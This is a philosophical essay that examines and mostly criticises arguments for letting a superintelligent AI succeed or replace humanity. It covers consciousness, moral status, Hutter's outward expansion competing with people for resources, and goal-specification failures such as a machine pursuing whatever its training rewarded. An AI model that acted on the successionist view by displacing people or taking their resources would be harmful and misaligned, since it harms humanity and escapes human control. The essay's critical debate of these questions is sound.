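Daniel Faggella, an AI analyst and writer, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. He expects it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers, so in his view intelligence alone wouldn't make a successor worth having. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that he explicitly opposes tormenting or destroying people, but his position still leaves open the replacement of humanity as we know it.

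Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* draws on Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be a "bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system. The piece suggests that Musk may have accidentally found the meaning of life. It adds that people have always identified with the next generation, however strange the future looked, and could do so even if that generation is made of silicon.

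Parents want their children to be happy and kind as well as clever, and usually to stay in touch, which weakens the appealing comparison with children. The bootloader comparison suits the magazine's purpose even less. A bootloader is valuable because someone wants to use the computer, so if that is our role, the question of what the superintelligence is for remains open.

Other people who welcome AI successors value them as a means to something else. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that AI could carry life from Earth to other worlds. Two of its example arguments mention AI-led missions that would take human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. Someone who hopes for this wants to preserve something human, and would be disappointed by a superintelligence that discarded the capsule.

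A technologist might also value technological progress for its own sake, arguing that sophistication is at least easier to define than pleasure or suffering. But being easy to define doesn't make something worth maximising. The smoothness of the universe is easier to define than either, and nobody wants to maximise it. A better test is to imagine two futures with the same technology, one of them full of misery, because anyone who prefers the other future cares about something besides technology.

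### Superintelligence without consciousness

A superintelligence could conceivably prove theorems, design spacecraft and explore the galaxy without experiencing anything. If such a system replaced us, nobody would be left to enjoy or regret anything.

Someone who thinks intelligence is the only ultimate value must say that a future with an unconscious mind is just as good as one with an equally intelligent conscious mind. This goes further than the life of thought without pleasure in the *Philebus*, where the thinker is presumably still aware of thinking. Many people who like the idea of minds spreading through the universe change their view at this point, because they were picturing minds that would find the universe interesting.

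One reply is that an unconscious superintelligence could never exist. Hutter believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Many philosophers disagree. If he is right, intelligence and consciousness always occur together, so we can't tell from real examples which of them we value. We have to imagine them separately, as Moore did with pleasure and knowledge, and an unconscious superintelligence still seems a poor successor.

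*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it is that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, and the most common answer was 100%. One consideration in favour is that it would be parochial to suppose that only non-digital systems could be conscious. These figures are encouraging for advocates, but even if some computer could be conscious, a particular superintelligence might not be.

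Someone who thinks that intelligence is valuable only in a conscious mind has a strong reason to wait until researchers understand consciousness better. If she is 60% sure that a particular successor would be conscious, then handing the future to it carries a 40% chance of a universe with nothing of value in it. A strict monist, who values intelligence whether or not it is conscious, doesn't have this reason to wait.

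### The people already here

Building a superintelligence might mean losing people, but it doesn't have to. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. The inward kind doesn't interfere with anyone else, but the outward kind competes with people for resources. He thinks they would probably have to flee, until the expansion became too fast to escape.

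A superintelligence could spare us and lose almost nothing. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation could leave us our share and use all the rest. For a pluralist who cares about people at all, that is enough reason to spare us. But a monist who adds up intelligence would take our share too if computers could get more intelligence out of it than eight billion people do, and they very likely could.

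*Against Coercion* (2026) gives two reasons, apart from the value of human lives, to reject plans to replace human beings with digital models. The first is that the models would be much simpler than people living in complex social and physical surroundings. This applies to digital copies of people, but most advocates of succession want something new and more complex. The second is that human civilisation is the only one that we know of, and its record includes inventing AI. This is a sensible argument for not throwing away something that works. The paper also proposes a contract in which people supply digital agents with energy and microchips, but this would protect us only until the agents could supply their own.

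Hutter's article poses a problem for anyone who hopes that more intelligence will bring more value. He predicts that life will become less valuable once people can copy minds as easily as files, because we value life partly because replacing it takes a lot of work. Someone with a backup from yesterday would have less reason to avoid danger today. He thinks it may become acceptable to freeze, modify or even kill AIs if they are abundant.

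He may be right about how people will behave, but he confuses what a thing costs with what it is worth. Printing made books much cheaper without making novels any less good to read. If minds have final value, making them cheaply doesn't reduce it. A sounder, related argument is that deleting one of two identical minds may lose less than deleting the only one, but this depends on how to count copies, not on what they cost to make.

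### Whether cleverer beings matter more

If a superintelligence is worth more than we are because it is more intelligent, the same reasoning seems to apply among people. A brilliant physicist would matter more than her brother with a learning disability, and a doctor with one dose of medicine should give it to the patient with the higher IQ. Few people who speak favorably of AI successors would accept these conclusions.

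They can avoid it by distinguishing the value of a trait from moral status, which is how much a being's interests and rights count. Musical talent may make the world better, but a pianist's pain doesn't matter more than anyone else's. Similarly, someone can think it wonderful that physicists exist and still think that a physicist has no greater claim to medicine than anyone else.

This is a good answer for a pluralist, but it weakens the case for succession. If intelligence doesn't give a being a stronger claim, a superintelligence has no right to push us aside. A strict monist will find it difficult to give this answer, because she has to explain why the brother's claim is equal when, on her view, his intelligence is the only thing of value that his death would destroy. She could say that rights don't depend on value, but then she would no longer be choosing actions by how much intelligence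 they produce.

She might instead say that everyone above a certain level of intelligence has equal status. This protects most people and gives a superintelligence no extra status for being further above that level. But she would have to explain where the level is set and what status newborn babies have.

Advocates sometimes accuse their opponents of favouring humans just because they are human. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025), which goes on to reject succession, puts the accusation well. If AI becomes better and more capable than us at almost everything, standing in its way might look like parochial selfishness. This would be a fair criticism of somebody who denied that a machine's suffering could count because it is made of silicon, but not of somebody who thinks that suffering counts equally in everyone, since ranking beings by intelligence favours a group too.

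### Writing the target down

Unlike someone who only campaigns for more intelligence, an engineer who has to build it needs a definition that can serve as the machine's goal. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss the proposal to program an AI to pursue what we want before it improves itself beyond our control. An engineer who valued intelligence for its own sake would likewise have to program the AI to pursue intelligence, and would immediately face the problems of the switch panels and dark rooms.

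She might choose a definition like Tegmark's, which sounds demanding. A speaker in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, apparently the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, says he has always favoured defining intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". He admits that on this view the goal doesn't matter, so a system that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would count as intelligent. He regards this as a limitation of how researchers now model intelligence, which seems right.

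Or she might train the machine on examples instead of writing a formula. Hibbard once suggested teaching AIs to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might then fill the universe with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied, in a passage quoted in *Magical Categories*, that a system better than people at recognising expressions wouldn't be fooled by these pictures.

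Hibbard is right that a machine taught with enough examples might well reject the switch panel, because people would. But a machine can know the difference between a face and a picture of one and still pursue whichever its training rewarded. It also won't learn from examples of clever people and stupid programs whether a million copies of one mind are better than two different minds, because its teachers disagree about that.

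The campaigner needs none of this if she expects intelligence to grow unaided. But if succession will happen whatever we do, it is hard to see what she is campaigning for. If our choices can hasten it or affect what kind of successor emerges, she is recommending some outcomes over others and needs at least a ranking of them. If she persuades a company to start, its engineers will still have to choose what to train the machine to do.
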